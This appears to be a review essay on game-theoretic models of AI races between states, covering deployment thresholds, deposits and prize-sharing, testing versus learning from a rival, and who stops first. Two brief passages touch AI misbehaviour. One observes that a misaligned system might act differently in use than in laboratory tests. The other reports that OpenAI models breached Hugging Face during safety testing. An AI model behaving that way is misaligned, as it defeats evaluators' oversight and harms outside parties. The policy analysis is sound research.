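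### Why the shared harm drops out

Tan, who circulated a first draft in December 2025 and a revised one in May 2026, starts from models such as Weeds's, in which a failed project costs the first mover only its investment. He adds a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them causes it, so the expected harm, (1 − p)D, reduces L and F equally. When a state compares the two, the harm cancels, and what remains is:

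L − F = (1 − 2S)pV − I

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)p], however bad the catastrophe would be.

He then compares this preemption threshold with two others. Deployment pays the first deployer only when L is above 0, a condition that he calls the survival threshold. It pays the two states together only when L + F is above 0. Let p be 0.8, D 100, I 10 and S 0:

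| Threshold | Condition | Formula when S = 0 | Value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | L = F | I/p | 12.5 |
| Survival | L = 0 | [I + (1 − p)D]/p | 37.5 |
| Joint | L + F = 0 | [I + 2(1 − p)D]/p | 62.5 |

When V is between 12.5 and 37.5, the first deployer expects to lose by deploying but would lose even more by coming second. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If V is 30, for example, the first deployer expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20. Between 37.5 and 62.5, the first deployer expects to gain, but less than the follower expects to lose. The joint threshold of 62.5 includes only the two rivals' payoffs, so counting harm to other countries would raise it.

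If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the preemption threshold stays at 12.5 while the survival threshold rises to 262.5, so the suicide region widens. In Proposition 3, Tan states that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold increases with D, but the sign is reversed. The survival threshold minus the preemption threshold increases with D, by 0.25 for each extra unit of harm in this example.

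His condition for the region to exist also contains an algebra error. The correct condition is D > SI/[(1 − 2S)(1 − p)], which any positive D satisfies when S is 0. Neither mistake affects the cancellation.

In this model, a larger catastrophe doesn't change the value of V at which states deploy. The widening means that the deployer itself expects to regret more of those deployments.

### What a state expects its rival to do

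Comparing L with F leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. At V = 30, a state whose rival would otherwise wait gets −6 from deploying and 0 from continuing to wait. Both states waiting is therefore an equilibrium throughout the suicide region, as long as neither expects deployment to become worthwhile later.

Tan replies that the RAND model describes the decision before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. In that race, a state that waits will suffer either defeat or a catastrophe. The reply is partly convincing, because a government that sees a rival building at full speed has good reason to doubt that the rival will stop. But it assumes that the rival will deploy. The bottom row of the RAND table contains the same cancellation because it makes the same assumption.

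Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much depends on this assumption. In the nuclear case, he gives waiting a value of about 0, because a state that holds its fire expects the peace to continue. The threshold for a first strike is then [I + (1 − p)D]/p, which rises with D and is the same formula as the survival threshold for AI. If states expected restraint in AI as they do in nuclear weapons, the threshold for deployment would rise from 12.5 to 37.5.

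A shared catastrophe can therefore deter a state that has some confidence in its rival. Suppose again that V is 30 and that a coin toss decides whose system takes effect if both deploy. Deploying leaves a state 6 worse off if its rival would have waited and 7 better off if its rival deploys. The state does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 54 per cent likely to wait. If D doubles to 200, the gain stays at 7 but the loss grows to 26, and the threshold falls to 21 per cent. The harm cancels from L − F, as Tan found, but it still affects how much trust is enough to prevent a race.

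*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the shared dangers of artificial superintelligence give rival states reason to cooperate. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. But losing control of the system would be disastrous, a rival might attack before it was finished, and its operators could use it to overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, which are only illustrative, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will, so inspections could be far from perfect. The paper also describes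 a state that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

A policy article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes an extreme form of the cancellation argument. It argues that the rational course is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize. That would follow if the rival were certain to deploy. If a government is unsure whether its rival will deploy, the risk is a reason to find out more about the rival's plans, and perhaps to make its own restraint easier to verify.

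Tan sees support for his model in 2024 and 2025, when the American and Chinese programmes accelerated even as experts warned of extinction. The evidence is weak, because governments would have behaved the same way if they doubted the warnings, thought AGI was far off or expected to gain from deployment. Observers can't distinguish a race at an expected loss from an ordinary race without knowing what the governments believed about p and D.

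### Thinking the rival is less careful

The harm stops cancelling if a state considers its own system safer than its rival's. Let p be the state's estimate for its own system and p′ its estimate for the rival's. Tan shows that, with S at 0, the advantage of going first becomes:

L − F = pV − I + D(p − p′)

He calls the last term the saviour premium. If p is 0.8 and p′ is 0.75, the preemption threshold in the example falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D then doubles to 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. In this case, greater concern about catastrophe makes a state more willing to deploy.

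Both states can hold this belief, although at most one can be right. Tan finds similar reasoning in the AI industry, where the heads of several companies have defended their part in the race by citing the dangers of leaving it to others. Two governments with little access to each other's laboratories might easily think the same. But the premium matters only if the rival would otherwise deploy, because a state that wanted to prevent a catastrophe and trusted its rival to wait would have no reason to go first.

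### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One of his remedies is a penalty that only the first deployer pays. The deployer would put money in escrow or a catastrophe bond beforehand, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

In his formula, the deployer loses a deposit P with probability 1 − p. With S at 0, the preemption threshold becomes:

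[I + (1 − p)P]/p

This equals the joint threshold when P is 2D, because the first deployer then accounts for the harm to both states. In the example, a deposit of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, and a deposit of 50 raises it to 25.

The formula doesn't match Tan's rule, under which a state forfeits its deposit for any uncertified deployment, whether or not a disaster follows. If the state were certain to lose its deposit, its threshold would be (I + P)/p, and a deposit of 40 would be enough to raise this to 62.5. The difference matters in practice because nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan acknowledges. He expects deposits to be most useful against disasters that are severe but survivable.

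Deposits are harder to arrange between governments than between firms. No regulator can make two rival powers pay, so they would have to agree on a custodian and on who issues the certificates. Tan also points out that a state might give up its deposit to gain lasting dominance.

His other remedy is to share the prize. It draws on proposals for a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute very large profits from AI. As the follower's share S rises, going first becomes less valuable. The preemption threshold reaches the joint threshold when:

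S = (1 − p)D/[I + 2(1 − p)D]

In the example, the follower would have to receive 40 per cent of the value, or almost 49 per cent if D were 1,000.

Equal shares would entirely remove the advantage of going first. L would always be lower than F, because only the first deployer bears I. But if V were 100, L would be 10 and F would be 20, so the race would become a war of attrition. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and the random conceding described earlier, the expected wait would be ten years. Tan regards sharing too much as a useful margin of safety, since a late deployment does less harm than a catastrophe. That is a good argument if the states spend those years making their systems safer, but a weaker one otherwise.

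The main difficulty with sharing is that the follower must believe the promise. A winner as dominant as Tan assumes could stop sharing at any time. A promise to share is most credible when the prize is least decisive, but the race is less dangerous in those cases anyway. States might do better to share something before deployment, such as access to the system itself or joint control of the computers that run it.

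Tan also argues that if monitoring could confirm that a rival was years from a deployable system, a leading state could stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment was worthwhile. But a lagging state would learn from the same monitoring when its rival was about to deploy, and might respond by deploying an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues reached a similar view of timing using a different model, in which openness is safer early in a race than near its end.

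### Whether a warning shot would help

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster will not stop the race by itself, although many people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating. His examples are a trading system that sets off a financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals, and terrorists who use an AI model to make a new pathogen. Such a disaster may raise governments' estimates of D, but D cancels. If each government thinks its own system is safer, a higher D will even speed up the race. Tan thinks a disaster would help only if it led governments to adopt measures such as deposits or prize-sharing.

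The prediction assumes that a disaster changes only governments' estimates of D. It would probably also make them less confident that their systems are safe, and p does not cancel. Suppose V is 15 and a disaster lowers both states' estimates of p from 0.8 to 0.5. The preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, which is above V, so each state would rather go second than first, and waiting becomes the only equilibrium. But if V were 100, p would have to fall below 0.1 before the states preferred to go second, and Tan expects V to be very large.

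A public disaster could also give each government more reason to expect its rival to hold back, if both see it and each knows that the other has seen it. Abraham and colleagues consider this shared assessment necessary for cooperation, and it could move the states from racing to waiting without any change in who gets the prize. But if each side blamed the disaster on the other's carelessness, it could have the opposite effect.

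### Harm that the follower partly escapes

The cancellation is exact only if the follower suffers as much as the first deployer and gains nothing from its rival's failure. Abraham and colleagues leave unequal harm, too, to future work. The following extension of Tan's model is original and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here. It keeps S at 0, lets the follower bear θD, and gives the follower a gain of W with probability q if its rival's system fails. The follower might take over the rival's markets, for instance, or use what it has learned to deploy a safer system. The payoffs become:

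L = pV − (1 − p)D − I

F = (1 − p)(qW − θD)

Setting L equal to F gives a new preemption threshold:

V = [I + (1 − p)((1 − θ)D + qW)]/p

The survival threshold is still 37.5 in the example, because the first deployer's own payoff hasn't changed. The preemption threshold varies with θ, q and W:

| θ | q | W | Preemption threshold | Between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 12.5 | Preemption at a loss |
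| 0.5 | 0 | – | 25 | Preemption at a loss |
| 0.1 | 0 | – | 35 | Preemption at a loss |
| 0 | 0 | – | 37.5 | Nothing, as the thresholds are equal |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | War of attrition |

D affects the decision to go first whenever θ is below 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling D to 200 raises the preemption threshold from 25 to 37.5, which would remove the reason to preempt at V = 30. If θ is 0.9, doubling D raises the threshold only from 15 to 17.5. Tan's result is therefore a good approximation for harms that are almost fully shared, but a poor one for accidents that mostly stay within the country that caused them.

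His other finding, that the suicide region widens with D, holds more generally. The region's width, from the preemption threshold up to the survival threshold, is (1 − p)(θD − qW)/p, which grows with D as long as the follower bears some of the harm. With θ at 0.5 and q at 0, doubling D widens the region from 12.5 to 25, even though the states also become less eager to deploy.

Comparing L with both F and 0 gives four regions:

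| | L is below 0 | L is above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **L is below F** | Stable waiting | War of attrition |
| **L is above F** | Preemption at a loss | Profitable racing |

With θ at 0.5 and q at 0, a state moves through three of them as V rises. At V = 20, the payoff from going first (L) is −14 and the payoff from going second (F) is −10. Deploying first has a negative payoff and is worse than going second, so each state waits whatever it expects its rival to do.

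At V = 30, L is −6 and F is still −10. If a state expects its rival to deploy, it now wants to go first, but both waiting remains an equilibrium. To choose waiting, each state needs to be only 25 per cent confident that its rival will wait, compared with 54 per cent when the follower bears all the harm. At V = 50, L is 10, and each state deploys whatever it expects its rival to do. "Profitable" here describes only the first deployer's position.

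A war of attrition occurs only if L is positive but lower than F. F must then be positive too, which requires qW to exceed θD, meaning that the follower must expect to gain more from its rival's failure than it suffers from it. In the last row of the table of thresholds, qW is 20 and θD is 10, so a war of attrition occurs when V is between 37.5 and 40. At V = 39, L is 1.2 and F is 2. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected wait until one state deploys is then a little under seven years.

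This range is narrow, and it disappears if θ rises to 0.2. If the follower bore half the harm, it would need to expect a gain of more than 50 from its rival's failure. Less reliable systems widen the range because the follower is more likely to see its rival fail. With p at 0.5, the same assumptions give a war of attrition when V is between 120 and 130. Two states are therefore likely to wait for each other to go first only if failures are common, mostly contained within one country and useful to the other. A catastrophe that ended the game would be neither contained within one country nor useful to the other.

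### When both expect deployment to become worthwhile

The four regions are based on payoffs at one moment, with p fixed. They don't account for further testing, withdrawing a system before it does its full harm, or changes in what the states expect to gain. Tan lets p rise with safety research, but he derives his thresholds from the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

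Waiting that looks stable at any one moment can break down as conditions change. In the earlier case where both states bear the full harm, V is fixed at 30, D at 100 and I at 10. At p = 0.8, deploying has a negative expected payoff, so both states can wait. But if research steadily raises p in both countries, the first deployer expects to gain once p passes about 0.85, and each state will want to go first. By Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning, this competition moves deployment back to the point where L equals F, at p = I/V, or one third.

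If the chance of catastrophe, p, follows Tan's learning curve at a rate of 0.5 a year, one state deploys after about ten months, when p is still about two in three. Each state then expects to lose about 67. If both had been able to wait, deployment would have brought an expected gain from about three years and nine months onward. The race could be delayed if the states doubted that their rival could move first, as happens in Hendricks's model. Sharing the prize equally would prevent the race, because neither state would then want to go first, whatever the value of p.

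Two governments can both hold back if each believes the other will never deploy. But if they have agreed to wait only until deployment is safe enough to be worthwhile, they also need to settle who will deploy then and what the other will receive. Otherwise each has a reason to break the agreement early.

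## 2024 to May 2026: Testing first or learning from a rival's release

Two states that agree to wait until deployment is safe enough still need a way to tell when it is. They could test their systems without deploying them, or learn from what happens after one of them deploys. Which method works better affects how useful a delay is and whether each state rushes to deploy or waits for the other to go first.

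### What a single society should do

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, however little anyone uses it. In their main example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive. When the disaster arrives, half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

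Society should begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years and that all should have it after about 40. If the advantage is 1.8 points, the first sectors should adopt it after nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. A faster-improving technology is worth having sooner, but it also does more damage if it goes wrong in a sector that can't abandon it.

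Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much of this depends on the assumption that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not they use the AI. He calls that assumption lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

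Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. If society could learn nothing, it should adopt the system when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. Learning changes that threshold:

| How society learns | If it can withdraw the system | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt fully below 40 per cent | Adopt fully below 14 per cent, partly up to about 29 per cent |
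| Through tests that catch half of harmful systems | Adopt fully below 25 per cent | Adopt fully below 18 per cent |

At a 30 per cent chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70 per cent chance that it discovers the system is safe and gains 1 in the second, so a reversible trial is worthwhile. If society can't withdraw the system, it should either hold back or start small. Gans's January 2024 draft misstates some of these thresholds, but solving the model directly from its payoffs produces the pattern he describes.

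Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early use, but leave the question to future work. Gans thinks laboratory tests can reveal a technology's direct effects but may miss those that depend on how people respond, as with AI in schools or on social media. Tests are also reliable only if a system behaves the same way in use as it did in the laboratory, and a misaligned system might not.

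When rival states can learn about an AI only through use, each has a reason to let the other deploy first and see what happens, but this reason disappears if they can rely on tests.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider how a government should regulate testing when it can't observe what developers believe about the risks. They find that the usual remedy, a tax equal to the harm done to others, fails because developers' beliefs differ. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a restricted trial and, after a trial, use the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 resembled such a trial but was voluntary.

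### Two developers that can test or release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines private testing and learning from a rival in one game. Two firms each have an AI system that is safe with probability p, and each can release it in the first period, in the second or never. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the firm pays a legal liability, set at 1 for most of the analysis. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market, and each gets half the gain or bears half the loss.

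By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether a released system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and suffers no further harm. If it is safe and the rival enters late, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. Choi and colleagues say the first firm has this advantage because users' data improves its system, it can use its own AI to build the next version, and customers find it hard to switch.

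A firm that waits can test its system during the first period. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe. The rival doesn't see the result.

A firm with no rival should delay release to run a test only if the test catches at least half of unsafe systems. If the test catches 80 per cent, the firm releases at once when the risk is below 56 per cent and tests first when the risk is between 56 and 83 per cent. Above 83 per cent, it never releases. These thresholds are high because a failure costs the firm no more than a success earns in one period.

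The two systems may also share flaws, because developers use similar methods or build on the same underlying models. Choi and colleagues represent this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the systems' risks are independent and 1 if both are safe or both unsafe. The probabilities are:

a = p² + ρp(1 − p) that both are safe

b = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) that a firm's own system is safe and its rival's isn't, and the same for the reverse

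c = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p) that both are unsafe

If the two periods count equally, a firm's expected payoffs over both periods are:

| In the first period | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both release | a + 1.5b − 0.5(1 − p) |
| It releases alone | (1 + k)a + [2 − (1 − β)(1 − k)]b − (1 − p) |
| Only its rival releases | (1 − k)[a − (1 − β)b] + the larger of 0 and b − (1 − β)c |
| Neither releases | 0.5a + βb − 0.5(1 − β²)c |

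The third row has two parts because the waiting firm learns from its rival's release. If the rival's system is safe, the firm enters late unless its own test finds a fault. If the rival's system fails, the firm enters only if its own test is clean and outweighs the evidence from that failure. The fourth row assumes that tests are good enough for a firm with a clean result to release in the second period.

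A firm that expects its rival to release should release too if the first row is larger than the third. A firm that expects its rival to wait should release if the second row is larger than the fourth. So both firms releasing is an equilibrium if the first condition holds, and both waiting is an equilibrium if the second doesn't. If each firm wants to release only when its rival waits, exactly one releases.

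Choi and colleagues focus on cases where releasing an untested system for one period loses money on average. With liability at 1, this means the system is more likely to be unsafe than safe. At lower risks, both firms release immediately, which also maximizes their joint profit.

### How correlation can strengthen the race

Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that each system is unsafe, the first mover keeps 90 per cent of the market, and tests are perfect. Nobody then needs a release to learn anything, and the two firms together would do best to wait. Their payoffs are:

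| In the first period | Independent systems | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.299 | 0.237 |
| Firm releases alone | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Only its rival releases | 0.268 | 0.156 |
| Neither releases | 0.349 | 0.287 |

With a correlation of 0.5, each firm does better by releasing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore release and get a payoff of 0.237 each, though each would get 0.287 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

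The correlation causes the race by raising the probability that both systems are safe from about 20 per cent to 33 per cent. A lead matters only if the rival also has a safe system to sell. If the rival's system is unsafe, a perfect test keeps it off the market, and the firm has the second period to itself even if it waited. The lead is worth a(k − 0.5), which is 0.081 when the systems are independent and 0.131 when the correlation is 0.5. Releasing alone brings an expected loss of 0.10 in the first period, so it is worthwhile only when the systems are correlated.

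When the systems are independent, there are two equilibria. A firm that expects its rival to wait also waits, because it gets 0.349 by waiting and 0.330 by releasing. If it expects its rival to release, it gets 0.299 by releasing too and only 0.268 by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute the second equilibrium to the fear of missing out. Because the firms split the market, a firm that releases alongside its rival loses only 0.05 in the first period, less than the lead is worth. In this example, a firm should wait only if it is more than 62 per cent confident that its rival will.

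Correlation also makes a rival's release more informative. Suppose the tests catch only 80 per cent of unsafe systems. A clean result lowers a firm's estimate of its own risk from 55 to about 20 per cent. If the systems are independent, the rival's experience doesn't change that estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate drops to 7 per cent if the rival's system proves safe and rises to 41 per cent if it proves unsafe.

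Even at 41 per cent, the firm would release. With this correlation, a rival's failure outweighs a clean test only if the test catches less than about 71 per cent of unsafe systems. When tests are better than that, a firm gives up little information by releasing at the same time as its rival. Choi and colleagues find that one firm's release then makes the other more eager to release, so fear of missing out can start a race in many more cases.

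### When each waits for the other's experiment

If the safety of the two systems is correlated enough and the first mover's lead is small, the incentive to learn from the rival can be the stronger one. Suppose the correlation is perfect, each system has a 59 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market.

If its rival releases, a firm gets 0.164 by waiting and 0.115 by releasing too. If its rival waits, the firm gets 0.099 by waiting and 0.066 by releasing first. Both firms therefore wait and get 0.099 each, although each would get 0.115 if both released. This is the same free-riding as in the earlier models of experimentation, except that here the firms can also learn from private tests.

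A larger first-mover advantage would overcome the free-riding. If the first mover kept 90 per cent, both firms would release, and each would get 0.115. But if the risk then rose slightly, to 62 per cent, the same advantage would cause a race, in which both firms would still release and get 0.070 each, when waiting would have given them 0.078.

Choi and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into three regimes. When the first mover keeps 90 per cent, they are:

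| Chance that a system is unsafe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 to 64 per cent | Both release too early |
| 64 to 73 per cent | Too few release, because each waits for the other |
| Over 73 per cent | Nothing, since neither releases early and waiting is best for both |

At lower risks, a lead is valuable because there is a good chance that both systems are safe and will compete later. As the risk rises, the lead matters less, and a firm gains more by letting its rival find out whether the technology works. At still higher risks, the first-period loss is so large that neither firm would release early even if the two coordinated. If the first mover kept only 60 per cent, the second regime would begin at a risk of about 55 per cent.

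The first two regimes show what can happen for some quality of test and some degree of correlation, not how one pair of firms would behave as its estimate of the risk rose. The joint benefit of early release falls as the risk increases, so once waiting is best for both firms, it remains best. A pair that was racing could therefore stop, but it couldn't go on to release too little. The table also assumes that the firms reach the equilibrium they both prefer when there are two. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause a race in the second regime too.

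Tests can improve without reducing the danger of a race. Suppose the risk is 60 per cent, the systems are perfectly correlated and the first mover keeps 90 per cent. If tests catch less than about 82 per cent of unsafe systems, both firms release, and this is the best way for them to learn. Between 82 and 93 per cent, both still release, although they would do better to wait for the test results. Waiting becomes an equilibrium only above 93 per cent, and even then a race remains possible. If testing improved from 80 to 90 per cent, both firms would therefore still release, even though they would now do better to wait.

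### Whether rivals should disclose their test results

*Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models two players that receive independent signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. The model does not include harm from unsafe technology. Choi and colleagues describe it as close to an extreme case of their own model, in which risks are perfectly correlated and the first mover takes the whole market.

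If the signals are private, a player about to go first has to consider that its rival may have held back because of bad news. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, because the player that wins the race may be the one that knew too little. To compensate, players gather more evidence and invest later than they would if they were likely to see each other's signals.

Disclosure might therefore bring the first deployment forward. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that this does not affect welfare when the two firms are alike and the winner takes everything, because competition to be first uses up all the gains either way. When one firm discloses more than the other, welfare is highest if the gap in disclosure is as large as possible. Encouraging both to disclose may backfire, especially when competition is severe. If firms choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy works best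 because it makes those policies less alike.

When states have dangerous systems, privacy also has a benefit outside this calculation, because people in other countries gain if the first state to deploy has gathered more evidence. But a state that hides a serious fault may let its rival deploy a system with the same fault. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, learning that the rival's system was unsafe would raise a state's estimate of its own risk from 20 to 41 per cent. So there is a stronger case for telling a rival about a specific flaw than for publishing every result, although each state would have to believe that the other wasn't inventing flaws to slow it down.

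### Applying the model to states

Choi and colleagues end by suggesting that the United States and China may need to cooperate to avoid a race to the bottom, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But their model is about firms, and several of its assumptions fit states poorly.

One assumption is that two firms that release together each bear half of the loss. This is reasonable if the harm depends on how many customers each firm has. But a rival's deployment is unlikely to halve the damage that a misaligned system does in a country's own army or power grid.

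Suppose each state bears the full harm of its own failure, and everything else in the example with perfect tests stays the same. If the systems are independent, each state now waits whatever the other does, so the fear of missing out disappears. If the correlation is 0.5 and one state deploys early, the other expects to lose 0.04 by deploying too but gain 0.156 by waiting, so it waits. Exactly one state then deploys early, and because that state expects to gain 0.317, each still has reason to try to be first.

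The same assumption explains why Choi and colleagues never find it strictly best for only one firm to release early. In their model, a second release gives the firms more information without increasing their total expected loss. Two states would face two separate risks, so it could easily be better for one to go first while the other watched. They would again have to agree on which state went first.

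The model also requires deployment to be reversible. If a state couldn't withdraw an unsafe system, the system would do its damage again in the second period. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, deploying alone would then be worth about −0.23 instead of 0.317, and both states could wait. Irreversible harm can therefore discourage early deployment if governments recognise it in advance. A government that wrongly believed it could shut its system down would still expect a payoff of 0.317 and deploy. The model leaves out failures that nobody survives.

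Liability is a further difficulty. Choi and colleagues use it to make firms take account of the harm they do to others. If a catastrophe does harm D to society, and a safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a further benefit of C, a lone firm makes the right choices when its liability is D/(1 + C). If D is 30 and C is 2, the right liability is 10.

Even this isn't enough when there is a rival. Suppose the systems are independent, tests are perfect, the first mover keeps 90 per cent and the risk is only 10 per cent. With liability at 10, the firms would do best collectively if both waited, but both release because the lead is worth 0.32, more than the expected loss of 0.10 from going first. Liability would have to exceed about 15.5 to make waiting the only equilibrium. If tests were imperfect, liability that high might also deter firms from releasing systems that had passed.

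No court could impose either figure on two rival powers, just as none could impose Tan's deposits on them, and a government has little reason of its own to count harm done abroad.

Choi and colleagues also recommend reducing the first-mover advantage and making AI systems less alike. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to weaken the leader's position. These aims may conflict for states, because a lagging state that built on the leader's open model would be less far behind, but its system would be more likely to share the leader's flaws. Gans recommends funding a wider range of AI designs so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. Two states with different designs would be less likely to fail together, though each would learn less from the other's failures.

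Finally, Choi and colleagues assume that waiting gives a developer time to run a harmless test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get far less time with new models before release, which probably lowers the share of unsafe systems they catch. It also reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Testing a system before deployment may therefore already expose a state and others to some of the risk the test is meant to measure.

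## July to September 2026: Who stops first when both would rather stop

If even testing a powerful AI system can do harm, a state has to stop building stronger systems to remove the danger, not just keep them unreleased. But stopping achieves little if its rival carries on. Fudenberg and Koh analyse this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, which they circulated in July 2026 and revised in August. They begin with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

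In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. While either is still developing, disaster strikes at a yearly rate, called the hazard, that rises as the more advanced of the two firms' technologies improves. A disaster ends all benefits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and each keeps the benefits of what it has built. The examples below treat the firms as states.

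### How far the race goes when each side sees the other stop

Suppose B has stopped and A is deciding whether to continue for a short time dt. Let u be the yearly rate at which further development raises A's benefits, and let z be the hazard. Continuing raises all of A's future benefits by a fraction u × dt, but A loses them all with probability z × dt. A should therefore continue while u is greater than z and stop once z reaches u. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of benefits.

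Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find a ceiling and a floor for the race. The ceiling is where a state that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would advance no further. The floor is where a state would stop if its rival had made no progress.

For example, suppose the value of a state's technology grows by 10 per cent a year. The state keeps half of that value if it is level with its rival and about 55 per cent if it is a year ahead. When the two are level, developing further then raises a state's benefits at a rate of 20 per cent a year, half of which comes from gaining share. Let the hazard after t years be 2e^(0.3t) per cent a year. It reaches 20 per cent when:

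t = ln(10)/0.3 ≈ 7.7 years

This is the upper limit. The lower limit is about six and a half years, because a state already far ahead has less share left to win.

The ceiling holds by backward induction. Suppose only one state is still developing at year 7.7. Even though its rival will never advance again, its gain from continuing no longer justifies the risk, so it stops. Now suppose both are still developing at that date. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. If it continues, it can gain at most what it would against a rival that had stopped, which is too little to justify the risk. So neither goes past the ceiling. The argument also works for more than two players, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

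The floor holds because a state whose rival has stopped gains at least as much from continuing as a state whose rival never started. The two states also can't agree to stop together before the floor, because each would do better by continuing once the other had stopped.

Between these limits, the states either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, both before it. If A stopped after five years in the example, B would go on until about year 7.3 instead of 7.7, because it would have less share left to gain. A would therefore end the danger slightly sooner by accepting second place. Both states stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium if stopping there gives a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier date. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the states stop together when a lead has a moderate effect on their shares, but separately when a small lead brings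 a large share.

The first version of the paper also conjectures that stopping early could backfire. If both the leader and a close second add to the danger, a state that drops out makes the race safer for its rival, which may then race for longer.

Perfect observation prevents an endless race, but two states that compete hard for position may still stop far too late. In the example, the chance that a disaster has already happened by the time they reach the ceiling is 45 per cent. If a one-year lead gave a state 60 per cent of the value instead of 55, the ceiling would move to nine years and the chance of disaster would rise to 61 per cent.

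### Late news of a stop

The backward induction fails if news of a stop takes time to arrive. In that case, a state that stops falls behind while its rival keeps developing, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether the other state has stopped.

They illustrate this with a case in which the ceiling is at zero, so both states would already like to stop together. A state's own development raises its benefits by 50 per cent a year, its rival's development lowers them by 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The hazard is a constant 100 per cent a year, which means that a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Their formulas give these payoffs, where 1 is a year of benefits at the current level:

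| What a state does | Average lag of 4 years | 1 year | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Its rival stops now, and it stops on learning of this | 4.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| It stops now, and its rival stops on learning of this | 2.2 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| It stops now, and its rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At every lag in the table, a state does better by stopping second than by stopping first, and better by stopping first than by racing forever. This makes the game a war of attrition in which a state concedes by stopping rather than by deploying.

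When news travels slowly enough, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Let α be the rate at which a state's own development raises its benefits and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average lag is longer than:

(hazard − α + β)/(rα)

In the example, this is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. Even with longer lags, there are other equilibria in which both states stop. A higher hazard lengthens the lag the states can tolerate, because it lowers the value of an endless race more than it lowers the value of stopping first.

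When news travels quickly, the states still delay, but only briefly. With a one-month lag, the payoff from stopping second is about 0.5 higher than from stopping first. Each further month in which both race lowers each state's payoff by about 0.6, so neither can gain by holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot, the time development continues past the ceiling, is at most proportional to the average lag once the lag is short enough. In the example, their bound limits the expected overshoot to five months for an average lag of a week and 15 days for a lag of one day.

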